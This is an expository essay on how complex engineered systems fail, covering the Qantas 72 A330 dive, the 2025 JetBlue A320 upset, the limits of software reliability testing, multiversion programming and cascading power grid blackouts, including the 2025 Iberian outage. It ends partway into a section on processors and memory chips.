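On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, calm weather when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau spent three years finding out why. According to its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the dive threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

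The flight computers had reacted to a false value for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, abruptly losing lift. The computers prevent a stall by pushing the nose down.

Three units on the A330 supply the angle of attack, each from its own sensor. For most measurements, the computers use the middle of the three values, so one wild reading has no effect. Airbus had a reason not to do this for angle of attack. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

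- They limited how fast the average could change.
- If any sensor differed too much from the middle value for more than one second, they ignored its unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much even for an instant, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

The weakness was that when the hold ended, the computers accepted whatever values sensors 1 and 2 supplied, without comparing them with sensor 3 or limiting the change. One short spike did no harm, and neither did another that began and ended during the hold. But if a spike was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted it.

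Airbus reconstructed the first dive by feeding false values into a simulator until the movement of the elevators (the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down) matched the flight recorder data.

| Time since first spike began | Reading from unit 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | Normal, about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False | 2.3°, held |
| Less than 1 second | Normal again | 2.3°, held |
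| 1.2 seconds | False again, at 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Normal again | Starts to fall gradually |
| About 3 seconds | Normal | Low enough for the nose-down command to end |

The false value of 26° triggered two protections at once. One prevents stalls and moved the elevators by 4°. The other corrects a tendency to pitch up at high speed and added 6°. The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but this had no effect for almost two seconds. The second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold, but the limit on how fast the average could change, which was meant to suppress spikes, then kept the false value high for longer.

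In a system with thresholds, the size of a fault does not reliably predict the size of its effect. In this case, a larger error would have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the computers would have switched to a reduced mode without the stall protection, and the elevators would have moved by 6 degrees instead of 10.

Spare computers did not help either, because all three of the A330's primary flight computers used the same algorithm. After the first dive, the computer in charge detected a discrepancy and handed over control. Less than three minutes later, with a different computer in charge, the nose dropped again, though less sharply.

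The spikes came from the first data unit. Its processor was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another. The unit checked its outputs for implausible values before the step that went wrong, and most of the false values were within the plausible range anyway. The ATSB could not establish what had started the fault. It considered software errors, vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Investigators know of three occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation. Two involved the same unit, which suggests that a few units are more prone to the fault than the rest.

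### How the flaw passed every check

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another problem. The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, first used the A320's algorithm, which had no 1.2-second hold. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the hold. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could use an old reading while manoeuvring, so it required the computers to take a new reading before starting another hold. The hold and the required new reading were each sensible, but together they allowed the computers to accept the second spike.

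Airbus's safety analysts worked back from dangerous outcomes to their causes, and forward from each component's known faults to their consequences. One of the outcomes they listed was a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew", which is what happened on Qantas 72. The only way they found for false data to cause it was for two units to give false readings simultaneously, and they put the chance of that below one in a billion per flight hour. For the data unit's faults, they relied on a list from its maker, which did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen only a very small number on any one flight.

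Simulation and testing had little chance of finding the problem. One of Airbus's simulators had several hundred inputs, and engineers cannot try every pattern of inputs over time. They test the stated requirements, the faults they have thought of and the faults they have already fixed. Nobody had a reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Even the real fault did not always expose the flaw. In September 2006, the same data unit on the same aircraft had produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path, presumably because no spike came at the wrong moment.

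The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by examining how the algorithm handled every type of input in each mode, especially during transitions between modes. This is practical for one small algorithm but much harder for a whole flight control system. An engineer looking at the right few steps would have understood the problem easily, but it was difficult to know where to look in a system whose final safety assessment ran to over 2,000 pages.

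The accident was also within the limits in the certification rules. European guidance required any failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than once per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). For a "hazardous" failure, which might seriously injure or kill a small proportion of the people on board, the limit was once per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). The A330 and A340 had flown over 28 million hours with one such event, a rate of at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the limit for a hazardous failure.

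One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. At 95 per cent confidence, a single event in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which exceeds the limit. Airbus had also set a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for this failure, and the observed rate was about 36 times that.

Once investigators understood the flaw, it was straightforward to repair because the false data had travelled along a specified connection, where engineers could block it without redesigning the rest of the aircraft. Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a data unit that showed the warning signs. When the fault occurred a third time, on 27 December 2008, the crew did so within 28 seconds and the aircraft flew on normally. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings are erratic (ATSB, 2011).

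### The A320 upset of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the airline identified a faulty elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of the computers that control the aircraft's pitch and roll. The NTSB initially said the dive had probably occurred during a switch between ELACs.

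Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) warned airlines about ELACs running software version L104. Regulators ordered airlines to replace it with the earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that the fix might affect about 6,000 jets. Most needed only a simple software change, but about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware.

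Airbus blamed the incident on "intense solar radiation". A fast particle can flip a bit in a chip, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, disputes the Sun's role. No burst of solar protons was in progress that day, so the centre considers a cosmic ray more likely. Both explanations are conjecture, since nobody has published direct evidence of a flipped bit. According to the SIDC, Airbus settled on radiation after its simulator tests had ruled out every other scenario it considered, but the real cause could be one it did not consider.

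Why the software was vulnerable matters more than where the particle came from, because particles strike aircraft electronics all the time and designers have standard defences. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Daniels, who has written avionics software for decades, describes the landing gear software of the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that it could detect and repair a corrupted copy. The main defence was to have several computers do the same calculation and compare results. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of its own. Airbus has not released the details that would confirm this.

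Regulators have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) kept the ban on L104 but allowed approved later versions as well as L103+. It still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. The NTSB issued a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, and its investigation was still open in late August.

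If Airbus is right that L104 was the problem, this upset also followed a change to a working design. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, one contributor was astonished that the developers had got the system right and then got it wrong when they developed it further. Qantas 72 makes this less surprising. Years of safe flight are evidence only about the version that flew, and a revision can remove a protection that nobody had recorded as necessary.

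### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that all meet their specifications. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong for the system around it. Her accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Designers, operators and regulators impose constraints, for example that computers must not push the nose down unless the wing is close to stalling. Accidents happen when the system's controls fail to enforce a constraint, whether or not any part breaks.

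NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that sensors in the legs had probably produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, and that the software had probably treated this as contact with the ground and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers expected the sensors to produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's report on the loss (2000), a system requirement forbade any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, but engineers had not properly carried it into the software requirements.

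Qantas 72 fits her claim only partly. The flight computers followed their specification, and Airbus had used a formal graphical language to reduce errors in translating requirements into code. But the data unit malfunctioned, sending values under the wrong labels and marking them as valid. Three undetected failures in 128 million hours was within the rate the unit's specification allowed, but treating the unit as having met its specification for that reason would stretch the claim too far, because almost any rare breakdown would then count as normal operation.

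The case better supports a narrower version of Leveson's view, that checking each part against its requirements cannot reveal a gap in the requirements. The ATSB cites her work and other research for the finding that most software problems in safety-critical systems come from incomplete requirements, but doubts that this diagnosis is much use here. Suppose Airbus had explicitly required the algorithm to withstand any failure of a single data unit. Its engineers already believed that it did, so they might not have run any further tests. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have helped, but the engineers would have had to think of repeated spikes to write it.

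The JetBlue upset is not yet evidence for or against Leveson's argument. If a particle flipped a bit and L104 had no requirement to catch the error, the upset would resemble the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. If the requirement existed and the software failed to meet it, the cause would be an ordinary defect. Investigators would need to publish L104's specification, or at least describe it, before anyone could tell which case applies.

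### Why testing cannot prove a rate of one in a billion

Regulators derived the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from a rough calculation. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

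Testing cannot directly demonstrate such a low rate. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 10⁻⁹, engineers must test for so long that a system at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a failure:

e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

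Testing would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines in parallel. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers correct the fault, they have a new program and strictly should start again. The 28 million hours flown by the A330 and A340 before 2009 would have supported a claim of only about one failure in ten million hours, even if Qantas 72 had never happened.

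Running simulators faster than real time does not remove the difficulty, because the calculation assumes that test conditions resemble those in service, including how often each unusual input occurs. Airbus's simulators could have run for a billion hours without an accident if nobody had programmed a data unit to send repeated spikes.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if engineers know only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is about even. Confidence that it will run much longer has to come from evidence other than the test record.

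### Whether independent programs fail independently

Using several programs for the same task might avoid this problem. Suppose two teams each write a program that fails less than once in about 32,000 hours. Engineers could establish that failure rate by testing each program for roughly 95,000 hours without a failure, which takes 40 days on 100 machines. If the programs failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

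In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases.

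The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, only about 126 joint failures would have been expected from the individual failure rates. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to one another made mistakes on the same inputs.

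The experiment's data show that writing several versions helps considerably, although the experiment is sometimes taken to show that it is useless. If an engineer picked three of the 27 programs at random and used the majority answer, at least two of the three would fail on about 37 cases in a million, averaged over all possible trios. That is roughly 19 times fewer than for a single program, but far more than the figure of about one in a million expected if the programs failed independently. The programs were small and written by students, so the exact ratios may not apply to professional avionics.

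Airbus uses different hardware and software in its primary and secondary flight computers, which protects against faults in one chip or one team's code. This difference would not have caught the flaw behind Qantas 72 if both teams had worked from the same algorithm, because both would have reproduced its 1.2-second hold.

### What makes airliners dependable all the same

Flying is nonetheless very safe. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal airline accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, about one in every 5.8 million, after a single fatal accident in 2023. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings from 2018 to 2022, compared with one in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. Airbus told the ATSB that its fly-by-wire models have lower accident rates than earlier generations of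 aircraft. Newer aircraft also benefit from better engines, navigation and training, so this comparison does not show that complex software made them safer, but the software clearly has not made flying more dangerous overall.

Regulators have never relied on testing to quantify software reliability. American regulators acknowledged in a 1988 advisory circular that it was not feasible to assess how many errors remain in a finished program. Certification instead requires more work on programs that could do more damage. Under the industry standard DO-178, developers must plan, review and test the most critical software most thoroughly. Under guidance for complex aircraft systems, developers should also trace each requirement to a higher-level requirement or a recorded design decision. This is hard to do for learned behaviour, which partly explains why regulators have proposed separate rules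 for machine learning in aircraft.

These procedures catch many errors, but there is no good way to calculate a failure rate from them. Much of an aircraft's safety comes from designing it on the assumption that some errors will get through. A basic rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so designers provide spare units, backup modes and limits on what each computer can do.

Limits on when the protections could act made the flaw exposed on Qantas 72 less dangerous near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only if a high reading lasts at least two seconds, but the computers reject a data unit after one second of false readings, so spikes from one unit could not have triggered it there. The other protection works only above about two-thirds of the speed of sound, faster than an airliner flies near the ground. In Airbus's simulations of a false dive just above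 500 feet, crews recovered easily. The ATSB could therefore conclude that the flaw was very unlikely to destroy an aircraft, even though nobody knew what had started the data fault. Thompson and Layzell similarly put a bound on the misbehaviour of their evolved circuit without fully explaining its mechanism.

Altitude also gives crews time. The A330's captain could do nothing for two seconds but still had ample room to recover, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to 37,000 feet. In Perrow's terms, a brief dive was only loosely coupled to a crash, even though the sensor was tightly coupled to the elevator.

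Airlines also report faults, independent bodies investigate them, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of a type. Three days after the order that followed the JetBlue upset, fewer than 100 of the affected jets still needed the fix, according to the SIDC. Identical aircraft share the same design flaws, so the same repair can be used across the fleet. This way of learning depends on the first failures being survivable and on investigators finding a cause that engineers can change.

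The protections work only where designers apply them. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Regulators had certified the aircraft before false readings led to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back.

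## Power grids and cascading blackouts

Grid engineers have much less control over electricity than aircraft designers have over flight computers, where they decide what each computer may send to the others. Electricity spreads across every available path between the generators and the customers. Engineers know the equations for power flow and the rating of each line, transformer and generating plant, so grids show how far such knowledge helps to predict the behaviour of the whole system.

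### Why a grid resists division

Suppose three parallel lines carry 300 MW from a power station to a city. Lines 1 and 2 are identical. Line 3 has twice their impedance (opposition to alternating current), so it carries half as much power as either of them.

| Lines in service | Line 1 (limit 150 MW) | Line 2 (limit 150 MW) | Line 3 (limit 90 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 120 | 120 | 60 |
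| Line 3 lost | 150 | 150 | – |
| Line 1 lost | – | 200 | 100 |

The city can only just withstand the loss of line 3. If it loses line 1, the power divides two to one between the other two lines, overloading both. Relays, the automatic devices that disconnect equipment to protect it, may then switch off both lines and black out the city, even though neither was damaged. Testing each line separately would have shown that all three could carry their rated power.

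A line with impedance *x* carries a share of the power equal to 1/*x* divided by the sum of 1/*x* over all lines in service. Removing any line changes that sum, and so changes the flow on all the others at once.

In a real grid, a failure can overload a distant line. Direct-current links are an exception, because operators can set how much power passes through them. During the blackout in the western United States on 2 July 1996, the sequence of failures jumped hundreds of kilometres several times (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015, *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*).

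### The single-failure rule

Operators guard against such failures with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements to stay within its limits after losing any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. The three lines break this rule at 300 MW. To satisfy it, the operator must reduce the transfer to 225 MW, so that losing line 1 leaves 150 MW on line 2 and 75 MW on line 3. Over 40 per cent of the lines' combined capacity is then unused in normal operation. After the failure, line 3 could carry another 15 MW, but the operator cannot direct power onto it.

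The rule is practical because the number of checks grows only in proportion to the size of the grid. Checking combinations of failures takes far more work. Hines and colleagues took a model of the Polish grid that satisfied the rule and simulated the loss of every possible pair of its 2,896 lines and transformers. Of the 4,191,960 pairs, 3,170 (about one in 1,300) caused at least one further outage, so the rule gave considerable protection even against double failures. But an engineer who tried 1,000 pairs at random would have had a 47 per cent chance of finding none of the dangerous ones, and checking every set of three would take about four billion simulations.

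N-1 also depends on having time to recover between failures. After the example grid loses line 1 at 225 MW, it cannot survive another loss until the operator reduces the transfer again. A storm, or the same error in several relays' settings, may cause a second failure before then.

A grid can be subject to the rule and still fail to meet it. In 2011, the loss of one 500-kilovolt line began a blackout that cut off nearly one and a half million customers in the San Diego area. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, noted that operators should run the system so that it can withstand such a loss (FERC and NERC, 2012).

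The usual calculations also cover only the flows and voltages after the grid has settled, not what happens in the seconds before. This omission mattered in Spain on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, a trade site, the operators' calculations had shown that the system was N-1 secure throughout that morning.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the event as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

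Unlike the overloaded lines in the example above, many lines in this blackout were carrying too little power, which tends to raise the voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in MVAr. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

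A transmission line supplies roughly *BV*² of reactive power and absorbs *XI*², where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are constants of the line. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much reactive power but supplies about the same amount as before. A lightly loaded line can therefore raise the voltage.

#### How the grid became vulnerable

The day was mild and sunny, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. Power and voltage oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the details from the final report. The first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, had a frequency of 0.63 cycles per second, and the panel traced it to power electronics in an area of southern Spain. During the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in distant parts of Europe swung against one another at about 0.2 cycles per second,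 in a pattern engineers already knew.

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes how Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure. They switched on more lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose because the additional lines supplied more reactive power and the reduced exports left lines more lightly loaded.

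The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest.

#### The last ninety seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones also cut back or disconnect |
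| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
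| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the Iberian system collapses |

The three large disconnections removed about 2,010 MW. Output from small wind and solar units had already fallen by about 208 MW, and demand on the distribution networks had risen by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels had switched off. Together these account for the loss of about 2.5 GW before the grid lost synchronism.

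Each disconnection raised the voltage because the plants had been absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules required renewable plants to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the local voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical ratio, the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The generation behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr when it disconnected. The voltage then rose at other plants, and protective relays disconnected some of them too.

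When the Granada transformer's overvoltage protection acted, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt limit used in Portugal. Voltage can differ between the two sides of a transformer, and Albustami and Taha note that the panel documented disconnections triggered by high voltage on the plant's side. An operator watching the transmission grid would not have seen voltage above the limit at Granada.

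The last 38 seconds were too short for manual action, an extreme case of what Perrow called tight coupling. The automatic defences were fast enough, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. In a shortage, the grid's frequency drops, and disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. The defences worked as designed on 28 April, but disconnecting customers and hydroelectric pumps also tends to raise the voltage.

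The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal lost all the demand they were supplying, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Operators fully restored Portugal's grid at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission system at about 4:00.

### What the panel blamed and recommended

The panel found no single root cause. It identified several weaknesses that made the voltage harder to control or the plants more likely to disconnect, and recommended changes to address them. Power Magazine describes the main ones:

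| Weakness | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage | Use voltage control wherever possible |
| Several large conventional plants often failed to provide the required reactive power | Monitor reserves in real time, and have regulators enforce the rules |
| Operators switched shunt reactors by hand | Switch them automatically |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts, leaving little or no margin before plants could disconnect | Keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts |
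| Some relays acted at too low a voltage or without the proper delay | Check their settings, and investigate every unexpected disconnection |
| Rooftop solar panels disconnected without operators being able to see or control them | Require small units to tolerate brief high voltages |
| Measures against oscillations raised the voltage | Improve damping and early warning across Europe |
| Emergency plans did not address fast voltage rises | Add protection against them |

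The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes another finding from these simulations, that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency. This counts against the popular explanation that solar and wind plants had left the grid with too little inertia. Renewable plants did contribute through the way they controlled reactive power, but their owners can change that without replacing the plants.

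As on Qantas flight 72, some parts failed to meet their specifications, while others met specifications that were wrong for the system. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections violated the requirements. But the renewable plants that kept a fixed ratio of reactive power were following the rules.

People disagree about how much the grid operator could have done. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish transmission grid, blamed conventional plants that did not absorb enough reactive power and plants that disconnected when they should not have. It said the accumulated events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". UKERC, a British energy research centre, considered the conditions challenging but not unmanageable. It noted that Red Eléctrica had identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

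Red Eléctrica's appeal to the N-1 rule is only partly convincing. Several things had gone wrong before the Granada transformer disconnected, and the rule does not cover every combination of failures. But the rule exists to stop the loss of one such element from spreading, and Granada supplied only 355 MW, about 1.4 per cent of the demand that Spain later lost. Counting the later disconnections as separate failures would excuse the cascade that operators need to prevent.

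The panel could explain how the cascade sustained itself, but not why each plant disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners had no fault records, and that clocks at different sites were not synchronised well enough to show the exact order of events. T&D World adds that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the disconnections in the group that removed 928 MW.

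### Where cascades spread

Researchers have used simulations to look for patterns that investigating a single blackout cannot reveal. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (2017), Yang, Nishikawa and Motter modelled the grid of the United States and southern Canada under 46 sets of conditions recorded between 2008 and 2013. In each trial, they removed three lines, calculated how the power redistributed itself, removed the next line to overheat, and repeated the calculation until no more lines failed.

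Only 10.8 per cent of the links between substations ever failed from overload, and 2.16 per cent accounted for about 85 per cent of such failures. Under any one set of conditions, well under 1 per cent of the grid's lines were vulnerable, with an average of about 48 in Texas. Large cascades were much more likely to begin near vulnerable lines than elsewhere, although they often spread far.

These results suggest that engineers can reduce the danger by strengthening a few lines that fail repeatedly. However, the vulnerable lines change with the season and demand. The sets of vulnerable lines under different conditions overlap more than they would by chance, but few lines are vulnerable under all conditions.

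Vulnerability also depends on a line's position. Lines on dead-end branches almost never overloaded, because power from a failed line elsewhere had no way to reroute through them. Among the vulnerable lines, those in the densely connected core failed most often. Spare paths help keep customers connected when a line fails, but the rerouted power can overload other lines.

Hines and colleagues studied which outages tend to follow which. They simulated many cascades in the Polish model and divided each into generations of outages at least 30 seconds apart. For every line *i*, they estimated the average number of outages that followed its failure, λᵢ, and the probability that any one of these affected line *j*, *g*ᵢⱼ. The chance that losing *i* leads to losing *j* in the next generation is then

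*h*ᵢⱼ = 1 − e^(−λᵢ*g*ᵢⱼ)

An influence graph has an arrow from *i* to *j* for each such probability. Failures move between neighbours on this graph, but those neighbours may be far apart in the physical grid, so even an accurate wiring map is a poor guide to how failures spread.

The researchers also used the influence graph to choose which lines to upgrade. They doubled the flow limits of the ten lines it identified as most important in spreading cascades. In new simulations, the chance of a cascade with at least 50 outages fell by 94 per cent. They then compared this with upgrading ten lines chosen by a standard ranking method, using 614 double failures that had led to large cascades. The average number of further outages fell from 55.8 to 42.5 with the standard method, and to 14.1 with the influence graph.

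Both studies mainly concern overloaded lines, and D'Souza notes in *Curtailing cascading failures* that the North American model does not capture failures caused by instability. A model with correct equations can still miss a cascade if it omits the equations that describe it. The Iberian blackout was caused by instability, and a map of the lines most likely to overheat would have been of little use in Spain, where light loading had helped to raise the voltage.

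### Blackout sizes and the critical point

Lines tend to fail in groups, so the number of failures varies more than it would if each line failed independently. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Vulnerability and Cosusceptibility Determine the Size of Network Cascades*, simulated 5,000 cascades for each of 24 sets of conditions in the Texas grid. The variance in the number of failed lines was between 1.2 and 40 times what independent failures would produce.

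They then built a statistical model from each line's chance of failing and the tendency of certain lines to fail together. In 21 of the 24 cases, the model's distribution of cascade sizes was statistically indistinguishable from that of the detailed simulations. The three exceptions were all periods of heavy demand, when accurate predictions would be most useful. Even where the model matched the simulations, it estimated only how often cascades of different sizes would occur and did not predict how a particular disturbance would end.

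Real blackouts also range widely in size. D'Souza describes their sizes as following a power law, in which the frequency of events larger than a given size falls by a constant factor each time that size is multiplied by ten. If the factor were ten, blackouts affecting ten million people would be ten times rarer than those affecting a million, but would do as much total damage over the long run. Very large blackouts would then be too common to dismiss as freak events, but still rare enough that a few years without one would be weak evidence about the risk.

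One possible explanation comes from a sandpile model that the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. Grains fall at random onto a network of sites. A site with too many grains topples and passes them to its neighbours, which may topple too. The pile reaches a critical state without anyone adjusting it, which physicists call self-organised criticality. In this state, one more grain may do almost nothing or start an avalanche of almost any size.

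Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and their colleagues proposed that grids behave similarly. Growing demand pushes lines closer to their limits, which makes cascades more likely. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed, and demand begins to use up the new margin. These opposing pressures could keep a grid close to a critical point without anyone intending it.

If each outage causes λ further outages on average, one initial outage leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − λ) when λ is less than 1. In the Polish model, the ten upgrades reduced λ after the initial failures from 0.92 to 0.79, which lowers the expected total from 12.5 outages to 4.8. As λ approaches the critical point of 1, the expected total grows without limit and the distribution of cascade sizes approaches a power law.

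The evidence that grids organise themselves in this way is weaker than the evidence that large blackouts are unexpectedly common. A power law can arise in other ways, such as from the wide variation in storm sizes or from engineering design. Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed that systems designed to withstand common disturbances efficiently can still suffer occasional huge losses. The blackout data may not even follow a power law. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman examined American blackouts from 1984 to 2002 and could not distinguish a power law from other distributions with many large events. D'Souza adds that failures in a grid, unlike those in a sandpile, can spread without direct contact.

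The value of 0.92 in the Polish model is close to the critical point, but it covers only one grid at one winter peak, which is not enough to establish that growing demand and repairs brought the grid there. Tracking how heavily operators load the same lines for years before and after major upgrades would provide better evidence.

Hines and colleagues doubled the limits of ten lines but kept the initial power flows unchanged. If operators later used the added capacity to carry more power, some of the resulting reduction in risk would disappear. Self-organised criticality would make this likely, but ordinary commercial pressure could also cause it.

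### How much of a cascade people can foresee

Albustami and Taha think the minute-by-minute path of the Iberian blackout would have been hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible in advance. To test whether a computer could have warned of the danger, they developed a method that estimates the voltage at each plant's relay after a disturbance. They tried it on a simulated 2,000-node grid, to which they added plants resembling those around Granada and Badajoz.

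In Albustami and Taha's simulation, a fall in renewable output caused a cascade like the one in Spain. The method had flagged that event as dangerous beforehand, along with 45 of the other 73 events they considered. Operators could have used this as a warning about the state of the grid, but not to predict which of the 46 events would happen. When Albustami and Taha set the plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, as the panel recommends, no plant disconnected, so operators can prevent a cascade without predicting its path.

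To use Albustami and Taha's method, operators need to know the conditions at each plant. Across four other simulated grids, the method certified 110 of 185 disturbances as safe when it had voltage measurements from inside the plants. With measurements only from the transmission side, it lacked enough information about 98 per cent of plants and could not certify any disturbance. Albustami and Taha have so far tested it only in simulations, where they know the relay settings. On the real grid, at least some of the settings were wrong, and operators could not see what many small solar units were doing.

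Engineers can also limit how far a cascade spreads by splitting a grid into islands, which are sections that balance their own supply and demand. Protective devices did something similar on 28 April when they disconnected Spain and Portugal from France, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. But permanent separation would prevent neighbouring grids from helping each other. Within hours of the blackout, Spain was using power from France and Morocco to restart its system.

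## Processors and memory chips

Chip designers decide where nearly every signal may go, whereas grid operators cannot choose which path the power takes. A large processor has tens of billions of transistors, which are microscopic switches that a voltage turns on or off. Designers manage them by working in layers. At each layer they use a simplified description of the one below and follow rules that keep the description accurate.

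This works so well that engineers often treat chips as the model of a modular system. Yet researchers have found memory rows that corrupt data in neighbouring rows, programs that leak secrets while running correctly, and processor cores that give wrong answers without reporting an error.

### From transistors to instructions

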